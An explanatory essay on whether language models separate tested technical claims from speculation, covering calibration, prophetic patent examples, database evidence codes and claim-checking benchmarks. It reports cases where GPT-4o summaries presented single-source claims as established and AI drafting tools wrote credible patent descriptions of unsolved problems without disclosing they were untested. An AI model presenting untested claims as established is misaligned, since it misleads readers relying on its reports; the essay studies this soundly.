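# Can language models tell tested technical claims from plausible speculation?

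## What it means for a technical claim to be tested

Technical writing mixes results that people have obtained with results they only expect. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from a great deal of this writing and now produce more of it in literature reviews, research plans and answers to engineers' questions. Researchers have begun to ask whether the models can tell the two kinds of result apart, and whether they make the difference clear to readers.

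Two invented sentences about an aluminium alloy show the difficulty:

- "The alloy with 2% magnesium keeps 90% of its strength at 150 °C."
- "The alloy with 3% magnesium keeps 92% of its strength at 150 °C."

Suppose a laboratory cast the 2% alloy, heated some bars and pulled them until they broke. Nobody has cast the 3% alloy, and the author got its figure by extending a line through earlier measurements. The two claims are worded the same except for the numbers. If the laboratory later casts the 3% alloy and measures the predicted 92%, the same sentence will describe a test result instead of a prediction.

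Writers in English can mark whether a claim was tested ("we measured") or is only expected to hold ("should keep"), but the grammar does not require it. Some languages require speakers to mark how they know something. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, the ending on the verb "burned" depends on whether the speaker felt the burn, worked it out from signs, heard about it or has direct knowledge of it. Technical English relies on conventions instead, and these are loose enough that a patent may contain a "prophetic example", which describes an experiment that nobody has carried out.

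### Five properties that come apart

A claim is *tested* if someone has run an experiment or check that bears directly on it, whatever the result. It is *verified* if the result supports it and others can inspect the record. A claim is an *extrapolation* if someone has inferred it from related results but no one has tested it directly. A claim's *evidential status* is the basis for it, whether a direct test, an inference or a guess.

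Whether a check is direct depends on the exact claim. In *Accelerated discovery of new magnets in the Heusler alloy family*, Sanvito, Oses and colleagues (2017) searched a computed library of 236,115 candidate compounds for new magnets. Of the 36,540 candidates that contained only transition metals, 248 were calculated to be stable, and 20 of those to be magnetic. The team then tried to make a few of the candidates and succeeded with two. The calculation directly checks whether a compound is stable according to the calculation, but not whether it will form in a furnace, which remained an extrapolation for every candidate that nobody tried to make.

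One of the two new magnets, a compound of cobalt, manganese and titanium, had the ordering temperature that the team had predicted, so the prediction was true before anyone tested it. A claim can also be false after it has been tested. In July 2023 a Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts, or carries current without resistance, at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The team had tested this claim by making samples and measuring them. Within weeks more than 15 laboratories had made their own samples and found no superconductivity, and several traced the suggestive readings to an impurity, copper sulfide. By mid-August the consensus was that the claim was false.

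Whether a claim is true is therefore distinct from whether it has been tested, and three other properties are easy to confuse with both. A claim is *likely* to the extent that the available evidence favours it, so its likelihood can change while its truth does not. It is *feasible* if people could achieve the claimed result with present knowledge and technology. (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, instead count a claim as feasible if it fits established knowledge and if experiments could support or refute it.) It is *confidently stated* if its wording, or a probability attached to it, expresses little doubt. For any two of these five properties, a claim can have one without the other. The cases below show this for the pairs other than truth and testing.

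| Pair | A case where they separate |
|---|---|
| Tested, likely | A steel bar from a new batch will sink in water. Nobody has tried this bar, and nobody doubts it. |
| Tested, feasible | Laboratories tested room-temperature superconductivity in LK-99 and could not achieve it. |
| Tested, confidently stated | A careful team writes that its measurements "may indicate" a stronger alloy. A brochure gives the strength of an untried alloy as plain fact. |
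| True, likely | A prediction market briefly gave a successful replication of LK-99 a 60% chance. |
| True, feasible | A flawless iron crystal a metre long would be far stronger than ordinary iron, but nobody can grow one. |
| True, confidently stated | A student writes down the wrong melting point without hesitation. |
| Likely, feasible | The first casting of a difficult new alloy comes out without a single pore. It could happen, but rarely does. |
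| Likely, confidently stated | A consultant flatly recommends one of two untried alloys on no better than even odds. |
| Feasible, confidently stated | An advertisement promises a car battery that charges fully in one second. |

Testing also comes in degrees. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems for open-ended research, distinguishes claims that are speculative, have support from observation, have survived a limited intervention, or have passed independent replication. A claim may also hold only within a stated range. The alloy that keeps 90% of its strength at 150 °C, for example, may do so only in thin bars. Even a published result may later be retracted. In 2020 the journal *Nature* published a report of superconductivity at 15 °C, under very high pressure, in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen, and in 2022 it retracted the paper after critics questioned the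 data analysis. A yes-or-no label for "tested" therefore simplifies, but it is useful because a reader needs to know whether a test exists before asking how good it was.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Many recent models also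 learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

Pre-training treats the two alloy sentences in the same way. After "keeps", it raises the probability of "90%" in one and "92%" in the other. The broken bars behind the 90% are not in the text, and the training objective has no separate term for how the author got the number. Sometimes the surrounding words do carry that information. "We measured" makes a description of equipment more likely to follow, so a model that picks up on such phrases predicts better. Training can thus teach a good deal about evidential status as a by-product, and *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises a related possibility in its title. But next-word prediction does not require a model to keep a record of how each claim is known, and it gives the model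 little reason to do so where the two kinds of sentence read alike.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a good predictor must give some probability to every plausible continuation, so a system that writes by drawing on those probabilities will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result by showing that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least roughly twice its error rate when it is used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, less some correction terms. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would help a model infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

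Kalai and Nachum also warn against blaming "autocomplete", because their argument applies to any system that fits the distribution of language, and people also produce one word at a time. But their argument is about whether a claim is true, and whether it has been tested is a further problem. A library with every false sentence removed would still contain true measurements and true predictions written in the same prose.

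Language models can answer a question correctly and still invent the citation, as *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes. It cites a 2023 study that found 86% of the references models produced from memory were invented, and a 2024 study in which the share varied by model and reached 91.4% for the worst. To improve citation, Huang, Chen and colleagues continued training two small models on documents with titles attached. Placing the title at the end of each document helped the models cite passages they had memorised word for word, but helped much less when a question called for a paraphrase or a combination of facts. Extra training examples that linked facts to titles in both directions raised the precision of citations by up to 30.2 percentage points. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar, earlier method that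 gives every document an identifier. Models can therefore learn where a fact came from if they are trained to do so, but a correct citation does not by itself show that a claim was tested, because the same paper may report both measurements and forecasts.

Models can identify the source of text more reliably when it is in front of them. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models some words to read, had them generate others, and asked which were which. The models recognised every word they had generated, which was easy because those words were still in the conversation. For words they had read correctly, expected accuracy ranged from about 91% to nearly 100% among the models with reliable estimates. Models have no such transcript to consult for knowledge they absorbed in training.

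### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is of a claim, and they judge its answers by two qualities. *Calibration* is how closely the model's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, of all the claims to which a calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are true. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks true claims above false ones, whatever probabilities it states. A model that gives 51% to every true claim and 49% to every false one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

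The *Brier score* is a single measure that responds to both. For N claims, where p is the stated probability of a claim and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The formula comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice those of the modern one. The score works as he hoped. If a claim's real chance of being true is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the stated probability p, and it is zero when p equals q. The same property later made such scores attractive as rewards for training models.

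Now take 100 technical claims. Fifty rest on a published test and fifty on extrapolation, and in each group 40 are true. A model says "80%" for every one of them. Since 80 of the 100 are true, it is perfectly calibrated. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is

(80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16

The model gives every claim the same confidence, so it has no discrimination, and its confidence doesn't indicate which claims were tested. Checking calibration separately for tested and untested claims would not reveal this problem, because the model is perfectly calibrated within each group.

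Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1. Meteorologists still examine these qualities separately. For example, Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Environment Canada, covers accuracy, reliability (another name for calibration) and discrimination under separate headings.

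Even with better discrimination, a model's confidence might not show which claims had been tested. Suppose a model assigns 100% to each of the 80 true claims and 0% to each of the 20 false ones. Its Brier score is 0, the best possible, but the tested claims and the extrapolations each still include 40 claims at 100% and 10 at 0%. Confidence gives a hint only if tested claims are true more often. If 45 of the tested claims and 35 of the extrapolations were true, a model could assign 90% to the first group and 70% to the second, and its score would improve from 0.16 to 0.15. Even then, a reader who sees "90%" on some other claim would not know whether it reflects a test or a very safe guess.

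Even when two claims are equally likely to be true, someone planning research has reason to care how each is known, though the probability is enough for a single bet on a single claim. A tested claim comes with conditions, samples and data to examine when something goes wrong. Extrapolations may also share a weakness. If fifty extrapolations rest on the same trend line and the trend changes, many of them fail together, and you can't see that risk from fifty separate figures of 80%.

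### Recognising status and marking it

Answering this question therefore requires evidence on both whether a model can recognise the evidential status of claims it reads and whether it marks that status in what it writes.

It is easy to mismeasure whether a model recognises tested claims, because the model may answer a question about whether a claim has been tested as if it were about whether the claim is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that models asked whether a user believes something sometimes answer whether it is correct instead. A model asked "Has anyone tested this alloy?" could make a similar mistake and reply that the alloy ought to work.

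A model can recognize that a claim is poorly sourced and still leave that out when it writes about the claim. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of web pages about invented facts. Several pages in each set repeated a claim that came from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the sourcing correctly in 97 of 100 cases. But when the next step in the process received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the sourcing to the summary reduced that to 3.

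The scenarios concern hearsay, not laboratory tests, and GPT-4o is an old model. Five stronger or newer models, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, presented the weak claims as established in at most 5% of cases, while still accepting most claims that had good independent sources. The good results for Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet depended on how the original source was worded. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the links between pages showed where the claim came from, both models treated most single-source claims as established.

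## Untested claims in patents and scientific databases

Patents and scientific databases both contain many claims that nobody has tested, and both have formal conventions for marking them. In US patents, verb tense distinguishes experiments that someone carried out from those the inventor only expects to work. In several biological databases, entries carry a code for the kind of evidence behind them. These conventions are older than language models, so there is a fairly long record of how people apply them and how often readers miss them.

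Untested claims in patents also matter for language models, because models learn from patent text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that Google's patent site contributed more text than any other website to C4, a collection of web pages used to train many models.

### Why patent law allows experiments that nobody ran

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor must describe it publicly. US law sets two main requirements for the description. The first, *enablement*, requires that a person skilled in the field be able to make and use the invention from the text without "undue experimentation". The second, *written description*, requires the text to show that the inventor possessed the invention on the filing date. A clear enough description can show this even if the inventor hasn't made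 a physical version.

An inventor can therefore patent something that does not yet exist. *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners, gives an example. An inventor named Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, the core of a laser. The court held that the fact that nobody had built one was not reason enough alone to refuse the application.

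*Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) traces the use of untested examples in patents to the way courts treated patents on machines. Most early US patents covered mechanical or electrical devices, and a skilled engineer could usually tell from a drawing how a device would behave. Courts came to accept the drawing in place of a working model. When chemistry patents multiplied in the early twentieth century, drawings were less useful, since the structure of a molecule does not always show how to make it or what it is useful for. Drafters instead wrote "examples" in the form of laboratory protocols, and courts accepted protocols that nobody had followed, just as they had accepted drawings of unbuilt machines. The earliest mention of the practice that Freilich found is from 1927, when a court remarked that a glue patent's reference to certain grades of raw cassava was "perhaps merely prophetic".

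The reasoning that made untested drawings acceptable for machines applies least well in chemistry and biology, where drafters now write most of their examples. Patent lawyers call these fields "unpredictable arts" because a small change to a compound can alter its behaviour in ways that no one foresees.

Patents also contain untested claims because examiners have no laboratories and little means of checking whether an experiment took place, while applicants have strong motives to file early and broadly. For instance, the inventors of a slow-release air freshener wanted a patent that covered many fragrances, so they added seven prophetic examples with recipes for scents such as "Sea Breeze" and "Lilac perfume oil". The examiner granted the broad patent.

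### The tense rule

For about fifty years the USPTO tolerated prophetic examples without any written rule. In 1980 a federal court in Delaware wrote that it could see no reason for the practice and that it misled the public. The office responded in 1981 by adding a provision to its manual that told applicants to indicate which tests they had carried out and which they had only predicted. The provision also barred applicants from including results in prophetic examples. Some patent attorneys objected, and after nine months the office withdrew most of the text. According to Freilich, it kept the permission to use prophetic examples and the convention of using the past tense for experiments that took place and the present or future tense for the rest.

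In a patent on an osteoporosis drug, the applicant reported early clinical trials as working examples. The patent also describes a later trial that had not taken place, a year-long comparison with a placebo that "is conducted" with 35 people, and states that analysis of the data "shows" better absorption of calcium. Only the present tense indicates that there were no data. The drug reached the market, and a court later found that the example adequately supported the patent.

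On 1 July 2021 the USPTO reminded applicants of the rule in a notice, *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021). An applicant who knowingly writes that an experiment "was conducted" when it was not commits fraud, and the notice includes the case of an inventor who admitted to writing up unperformed experiments entirely in the past tense. Examiners do not normally question results, whether actual or predicted. But if the wording leaves real doubt about which kind they are, an examiner may reject the claims, and the applicant can then respond with an actual test or with arguments that the prediction is sound. The USPTO recommends, but does not require, that applicants label prophetic examples or set them apart.

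The January 2024 revision of the manual keeps the tense convention. It also incorporates the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Amgen v. Sanofi*, which limits how broadly an applicant can claim based on a few examples. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies by their structure and claimed every antibody that performed the same function, a class of millions. The Court found the patents invalid because "the more one claims, the more one must enable". The 26 antibodies existed, so the case was about how far a patent can extrapolate from real examples, not about invented experiments. Examiners still may not reject an application merely because its examples are prophetic, although the absence of working examples is one of several factors they consider.

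European practice is stricter than American practice. In decision T 792/00 (2002), a board of appeal of the European Patent Office considered a patent whose only relevant example was a hypothetical protocol. It held that a patentee who relies on such an example must prove that the protocol works as stated, and that evidence for a variation of it is unlikely to be enough. In the United States, the challenger must show that the example does not work. Freilich and Ouellette write in *Science Fiction* (2019) that Canada, Japan and China also view prophetic examples more sceptically than the United States does. Since companies file the same text in many countries, American prophetic examples appear in patents there too, and translators may lose the verb tense that distinguishes them from tested examples.

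### How common prophetic examples are

Freilich used the tense rule to count prophetic examples in every electronically available US patent in chemistry and biology from 1976 to May 2017, and every published application from 2001. These 2,214,558 documents contained 12,300,156 examples. Software searched each document for a section of examples, split it into individual examples, and classed those in the present tense as prophetic and those in the past tense as working. Some applications later became patents, so the two columns below overlap.

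| | Granted patents | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,160,471 | 1,054,087 |
| Documents with an examples section | 559,406 | 463,743 |
| Prophetic examples | 1,049,042 (17% of examples) | 964,321 (16%) |
| Share of documents with examples that mix both kinds | 24% | 38% |
| Share of documents with examples that have only prophetic ones | 6% | 3% |

Freilich's summary for a law blog, *Freilich on Prophetic Examples*, reports the result as "almost one quarter of patents", but the 24% in the table covers only granted patents that contain both kinds of example. Another 6% contain only prophetic examples, so 30% have at least one. These percentages exclude the half of patents in which the software found no examples section, so the 30% amounts to about 14% of all the granted patents in the study.

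To check the software, a patent agent read 100 randomly chosen examples and disagreed with its classification of nine. It had misclassified six prophetic examples as working and three working examples as prophetic. These errors suggest that the software undercounts prophetic examples, which fits the wording "at least 17%", but nine errors are too few to be confident of that. The 91% accuracy is also less impressive because most examples are working ones. Suppose the software had marked 17 of the 100 as prophetic, the same share as among granted patents. Three of those would be wrong and it would have missed six others, so it would have found 14 of the 20 prophetic examples, while classifying every example as working would have been 80% accurate.

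All nine errors came from misread verbs, so the check measured how well the software recognises tense, not how well tense matches what happened in the laboratory. Freilich gives reasonable arguments that the match is good. If a patent uses the past tense for an experiment that was never run, its owner can lose the whole patent. Using the present tense for a real experiment brings no penalty but has some legal disadvantages, and a drafter who switches to the past tense for some experiments is unlikely to leave other real ones in the present.

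That last argument works only for patents that contain both tenses, so it does not help with the 6% written in the present tense throughout, some of which may come from drafters who wrote all their procedures that way. Freilich and Ouellette reprint a chemical synthesis from a patent granted in 1976 as an example of one that had likely not been carried out when the inventors applied. It ends with 1.8 grams of product that melts at 183–184 °C. The patent is five years older than the written tense rule, and chemists usually get a melting range one degree wide by measuring it. Both facts are reasons to doubt that the synthesis was a forecast, but it may have been one, and neither a person nor a model can tell from the text alone.

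A patent can report detailed results for an experiment that nobody has run. When Freilich read 1,000 randomly chosen prophetic examples, 42% contained a procedure and no results, 17% reported results in general terms, and 41% reported detailed results, usually with numbers. One example describes a plastic whose stiffness is "increased by about 10% or more" over that of another example. A reader would take a figure like that for a measurement if it appeared in a journal article.

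### What scientists do with them

The detail would do little harm if scientists recognised the tense convention. To test whether they do, Freilich randomly sampled 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and had been cited in scientific publications. For each patent, she took the first citing work other than a patent that Google Scholar listed, and judged whether that work made clear that the information was prophetic. In 99 of the 100 cases, it did not. The exception was a review of microneedles, tiny needles that deliver drugs through the skin, written by an inventor on 34 patents and applications. The review noted that the idea dated from the 1970s but that no one had demonstrated it experimentally until the 1990s.

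For a random sample of this size, 99 out of 100 implies that the true rate among such citations is very probably above 94%. Freilich's abstract describes the 99% as articles that cite the examples "as if they contained factual information", but the test was only whether the citing work made the prophetic status clear. Some works leave that status unclear and also present the prediction as fact, such as one stating that a dehydration reaction "has been carried out over solid acid catalysts". Another merely lists a type of chemical among the known routes to a compound. It may cite the patent only for the idea, which a chemist can do without believing that anyone has tried it.

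The sample has other limits. It leaves out patents that mix working and prophetic examples, which are four times as common and in which a citation may well refer to a real experiment. It has no comparison group of citations to working examples, so it can't show whether authors word the two differently. Every patent in it is also in the present tense throughout, and tense is least reliable in such patents as a sign that no experiment took place. The check therefore provides little evidence of how many false results have entered the literature, though these limits don't make it likely that scientists generally notice prophetic examples.

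That would depend on how often the predictions are wrong, which Freilich did not measure directly. As indirect evidence, owners abandon patents with prophetic examples more often. One prophetic example is associated with 9% higher odds of abandonment four years after the grant, and twenty with almost 35% higher odds. An owner might abandon a patent because the experiment failed when someone finally tried it, but Freilich acknowledges that the owner may also have run out of money or never have cared much about the project. Examiners do not seem to filter out bad predictions. Nobody mentioned the prophetic examples in the files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and that examiners had at first rejected for inadequate description or doubtful usefulness.

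### The case for prophetic examples, and the proposed label

Defenders of prophetic examples make two main arguments. First, an inventor who can file before running every experiment tells the public about the idea sooner. Second, a small firm may need a patent to raise money for the experiments, in which case a rule requiring results first would leave it without the patent or the money. A drug company is in a similar position, because trials in people can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

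Freilich finds that the situations usually offered to justify prophetic examples account for few of them. Small entities, a category that includes individuals and universities, wrote 13% of the prophetic examples in granted patents. In a sample of 1,000 examples, only 1.9% described studies in people, and more than 90% described in vitro work, which an inventor could often do without a regulator's permission. The small firms that used prophetic examples may still have needed them, which is one reason Freilich does not recommend a ban.

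A label would avoid the dispute because it takes nothing away from the applicant. Freilich and Ouellette propose that patent offices require a heading such as "hypothetical experiment", or an introductory phrase stating that the results are expected. Examiners and courts already know the tense rule, so the legal effect of an example would stay the same. Other readers would learn that the example is hypothetical, which they now tend to miss.

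Freilich and Ouellette also interviewed 26 patent drafters in chemistry and biology about labelling prophetic examples. The drafters' own use of such examples ranged from never to more than half of their applications. They generally conceded that scientists might misread the tense, and agreed that a patent with labelled examples would be just as strong. Several saw an advantage in the present system because investors might not be able to tell predicted results from real ones. Freilich and Ouellette answer, convincingly, that this benefit is not worth preserving. The USPTO's notice two years later recommended the label but did not require it, so applicants who gain from the confusion can still leave their examples unlabelled.

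In the longer study, Freilich goes further, proposing that applicants be required to explain why they expect an experiment to work and be given a grace period to replace predictions with results. The law would also stop presuming that prophetic examples work. This last change would matter most to rival inventors, because an untested example can block a later patent on the same thing. In one case, an earlier patent's prophetic example described a woman with asthma inhaling iodide. The patent office later refused other inventors a patent on using iodide against microbes, reasoning that anyone who followed the asthma example would also have killed microbes.

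US courts have since confirmed the presumption in a dispute over CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Agilent Technologies held two patents on chemically modified guide molecules, which direct the tool to a chosen stretch of DNA. A competitor, Synthego, pointed to an earlier application by another company, Pioneer Hi-Bred. *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement* (Crouch, 2025) describes it as an abandoned application with prophetic examples that no one had put into practice. Agilent called it a research plan. According to *The Power of Prophetic Disclosures* (Patel, 2026), the appeals court ruled in June 2025 that the application's clear statements that the molecules would function were enough, even without data. The court also ruled that Agilent had not overcome the presumption that a skilled person could have made at least one of the molecules. Agilent lost its patent claims. *High Court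 Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute* (Kass, 30 March 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Patel defends the presumption as practical because examiners cannot test old documents in a laboratory, and an owner who has evidence against a document can still present it. This may be sound law, but it can mislead anyone who uses patent records as evidence about the world. A ruling that an earlier document "anticipated" an invention means that the document described the invention well enough, even if nobody ever made it work.

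### Software and language models on patent examples

Freilich's tense-reading program is a rare published attempt to sort prophetic from working examples automatically. No published study appears to have tested a language model on this task. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024), a survey of the field, defines prophetic examples and notes that researchers had not extensively investigated recent large models on patents. A current model could presumably tell present from past tense far more reliably than Freilich's program, which missed six prophetic examples in 100. It matters more whether the model would apply the convention without a prompt, for instance when summarising a patent for an engineer, because changing "is heated" to "the inventors heated" would remove the only sign that the example is prophetic.

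Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, used two specialised drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, and the general chatbot ChatGPT-4o to write patent descriptions of four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two existed and were well documented, and two were hypothetical, for problems that no one had solved. For the existing technologies, the tools generally gave enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the invention, though with some errors. For the hypothetical ones, Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that none of the tools produced a workable solution. The descriptions did not disclose this, and they looked credible but were wrong or speculative. Fang, a former patent examiner, said that they would often have satisfied the scrutiny that examiners now apply.

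This was a small test of three tools, and ChatGPT-4o is several generations old. The task also partly encouraged the failure, because patent writers are supposed to sound sure that the invention works, and a human drafter with the same instructions might have done the same. The study judged whole descriptions, so it did not measure how often the tools invented experiments or which tense they used. Still, it shows that the tools wrote about a solved problem and an unsolved one in much the same way, and that a reader could not count on the wording or the examiner to reveal the difference.

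Drafting tools may make prophetic examples more common by reducing the cost of an attorney's time, which Freilich lists among the reasons applicants do not write more of them. Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, warn that people who have invented nothing could use generative AI to exploit gaps in the disclosure rules. Among other remedies, Ouellette and Fang propose requiring inventors either to build at least one version before filing or to meet a stricter standard of description. The USPTO has so far issued guidance that people must review AI-drafted applications, which Ouellette and colleagues consider insufficient.

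### Databases that record how an entry is known

Patent examples also reach readers through databases. Freilich notes that the European Bioinformatics Institute used software to extract 15 million chemical structures from patents, and that several commercial databases also include prophetic material. Because a table lists a structure or melting point without a verb, readers can't use tense to tell whether it was tested. The database would need a separate field for evidential status.

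Some biological databases have such a field. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do, and biologists use it to annotate many species. Each annotation links a gene product to a function and carries a reference and an evidence code. A few of the codes show the range:

| Code | Basis for the annotation | Direct test of this gene product |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory assay | Yes |
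| ISS | A curator's judgement that its sequence or structure resembles that of a studied one | No |
| IEA | Automatic assignment, without individual review by a curator | No |
| TAS | A published statement that cites its original source | Perhaps, in the source |
| ND | A curator searched and found no data | No |

The Gene Ontology's evidence codes come close to explicitly labeling claims as tested or extrapolated. A curator who uses the code ISS (inferred from sequence or structural similarity) is also expected to name the similar gene product, which should have its own experimental evidence so that one inference does not rest on another. Unlike the grades that medical reviewers give to a body of studies, the codes record the kind of evidence rather than its strength, and the Gene Ontology's curators warn users not to read them as a ranking of quality.

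*Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) supports that warning. It compared successive releases of the annotations to see whether later experiments confirmed or contradicted the automatic ones. The automatic annotations had improved over the years and were about as reliable as those that curators inferred without experimental evidence. A user who assumed that annotations marked IEA were poor and discarded them all would lose many true statements. The code is still useful for identifying annotations that nobody has yet checked by experiment.

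Since October 2006, the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of three-dimensional protein structures, has accepted only structures that rest substantially on experimental measurements. It excludes purely theoretical models instead of labeling them with codes. Pressure on this rule grew when AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, began to predict structures from protein sequences with high accuracy. In 2022 the archive's US branch began showing about a million computed models on its website beside some 200,000 experimental structures. Different icons mark the two kinds, and users can exclude computed models from a search.

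AlphaFold's models also have a confidence score for each part of the protein. The website shows this score separately from whether anyone has measured the structure, so even a model with a very high score has the icon of a computed one. A language model's prose tends to merge confidence with measurement. The boundary between computed and experimental structures is not perfectly clean, since scientists produce an experimental structure by fitting a model to their data, sometimes starting from an AlphaFold prediction. But a reader can look up the data and see how good the fit is.

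### How wrong annotations spread

Evidence codes and icons help only where people keep them attached to the claims. Most proteins in the large sequence databases have never been tested in an assay. Their descriptions come from software that found a similar sequence and copied its label. If the first label was wrong, or right only for that protein, the copies are wrong too, and each can be copied again.

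Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often database labels were wrong for 37 families of enzymes whose functions experiments had established. They checked whether each sequence labelled as a family member resembled the known members closely enough and had the specific amino acids that the reaction needs. Swiss-Prot, which curators review by hand, had an error rate close to zero for most families. In three other large databases, the average error across groups of related families ranged from 5% to 63%, and for 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. In one of these databases, the share of errors rose between 1993 and 2005. Most errors were "overpredictions", in which the label named a more specific function than the evidence supported. The claim about the 3% magnesium alloy in the previous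 section likewise extends a result from one case to a similar one without a new test.

Schnoes and colleagues judged the labels by computer, whereas Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) also ran laboratory tests. For *Experimental and Computational Investigation of Enzyme Functional Annotations*, they screened 122 representative sequences from one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, for the activity predicted by their label. From the results and comparisons of sequence and structure, they concluded that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were mislabeled. Across all classes in BRENDA, a large enzyme database, nearly 18% of sequences bore no resemblance to any experimentally studied member of their class. The 78% comes from a single class, so it may not apply to enzymes in general, and some of the labels counted in the 18% may be right. Still, both figures suggest that the problem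 Schnoes and colleagues described persisted twelve years later.

Machine learning has since taken over part of the labelling. In *Limitations of Current Machine Learning Models in Predicting Enzymatic Functions for Uncharacterized Proteins*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) individually checked predictions for more than 450 proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions were supposedly unknown. Most of the predictions were not new discoveries, and some contained basic logical errors that a human curator would have avoided by checking what biologists already knew about the organism. The programs learned from the same databases, though they were not chatbot-style language models. When a program learns a wrong label, it repeats the error as a new prediction, with no record of the source.

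## Benchmarks that check claims against published research

A language model with a search tool can check the original papers, unlike the programs that copied wrong enzyme labels. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure how well models do this. Most give a model a claim and compare its verdict with one that experts have already reached.

### Search, select, label

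To check the claim that an alloy with 2% magnesium keeps 90% of its strength at 150 °C, a system first searches for papers likely to bear on it. It then picks out sentences that contain evidence, such as one giving the strength of the heated alloy. Finally, it compares those sentences with the claim and labels the claim "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information". Errors at an early step carry over to later ones, so even a model that reads perfectly will fail if the search missed the paper.

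SciFact, which Wadden and colleagues released in 2020, pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts and marks the sentences that support or contradict each claim. Its 2022 successor, SciFact-Open, requires a system to find the evidence in the wider literature. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.3% accuracy on SciFact-Open for a claim checker built to audit AI research agents.

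*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested the later steps on 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact, a collection of claims from clinical research. Each claim came with one document, and software picked the document's five most relevant sentences for the models to judge. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the claims that deserve a label and seldom applies the label wrongly. Qwen3 8B averaged 0.79 over the three labels, Llama 3.1 8B 0.72 and Mistral 7B 0.64. An older kind of classifier, which judged the sentences one at a time, averaged 0.32. The three language models are small, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so current models can do at least this well.

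The three language models differed mostly on refuted claims. Qwen3 correctly identified 80% of them, Llama 39% and Mistral 27%. Llama labeled most of the ones it missed "not enough evidence", so a reader who relied on it would have mistaken many refuted claims for open questions.

### What "not enough information" can mean

A system might return "not enough information" for the alloy claim because nobody has cast the alloy, because a laboratory tested it but the search did not find the paper, or because two laboratories tested it and disagreed. The claim is untested only in the first case, and the label does not show which case applies. An engineer would run the test in the first case, search harder in the second, and find out why the results differ in the third.

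Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that Qwen3 gave the label "not enough evidence" to 96% of the claims that deserved it, but also to 34% of the claims that the documents supported. Some of these errors may come from the step that selects five sentences for the model to read. On a separate set of claims, the selection included a relevant sentence 94% of the time, so the model sometimes had no relevant evidence. The researchers also tried a more cautious rule, which accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the classifier agreed with Qwen3 and otherwise recorded "not enough evidence". This rule corrected 11 errors but overturned 133 correct answers.

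Their benchmark also covers only part of what "not enough evidence" can mean. They left out the SciFact claims that had no evidence, so every claim with this label comes from CliniFact, where it means that one particular document does not settle the claim. CliniFact separately labels some claims "inconclusive", but the researchers removed all 383 of them because their system had no matching answer.

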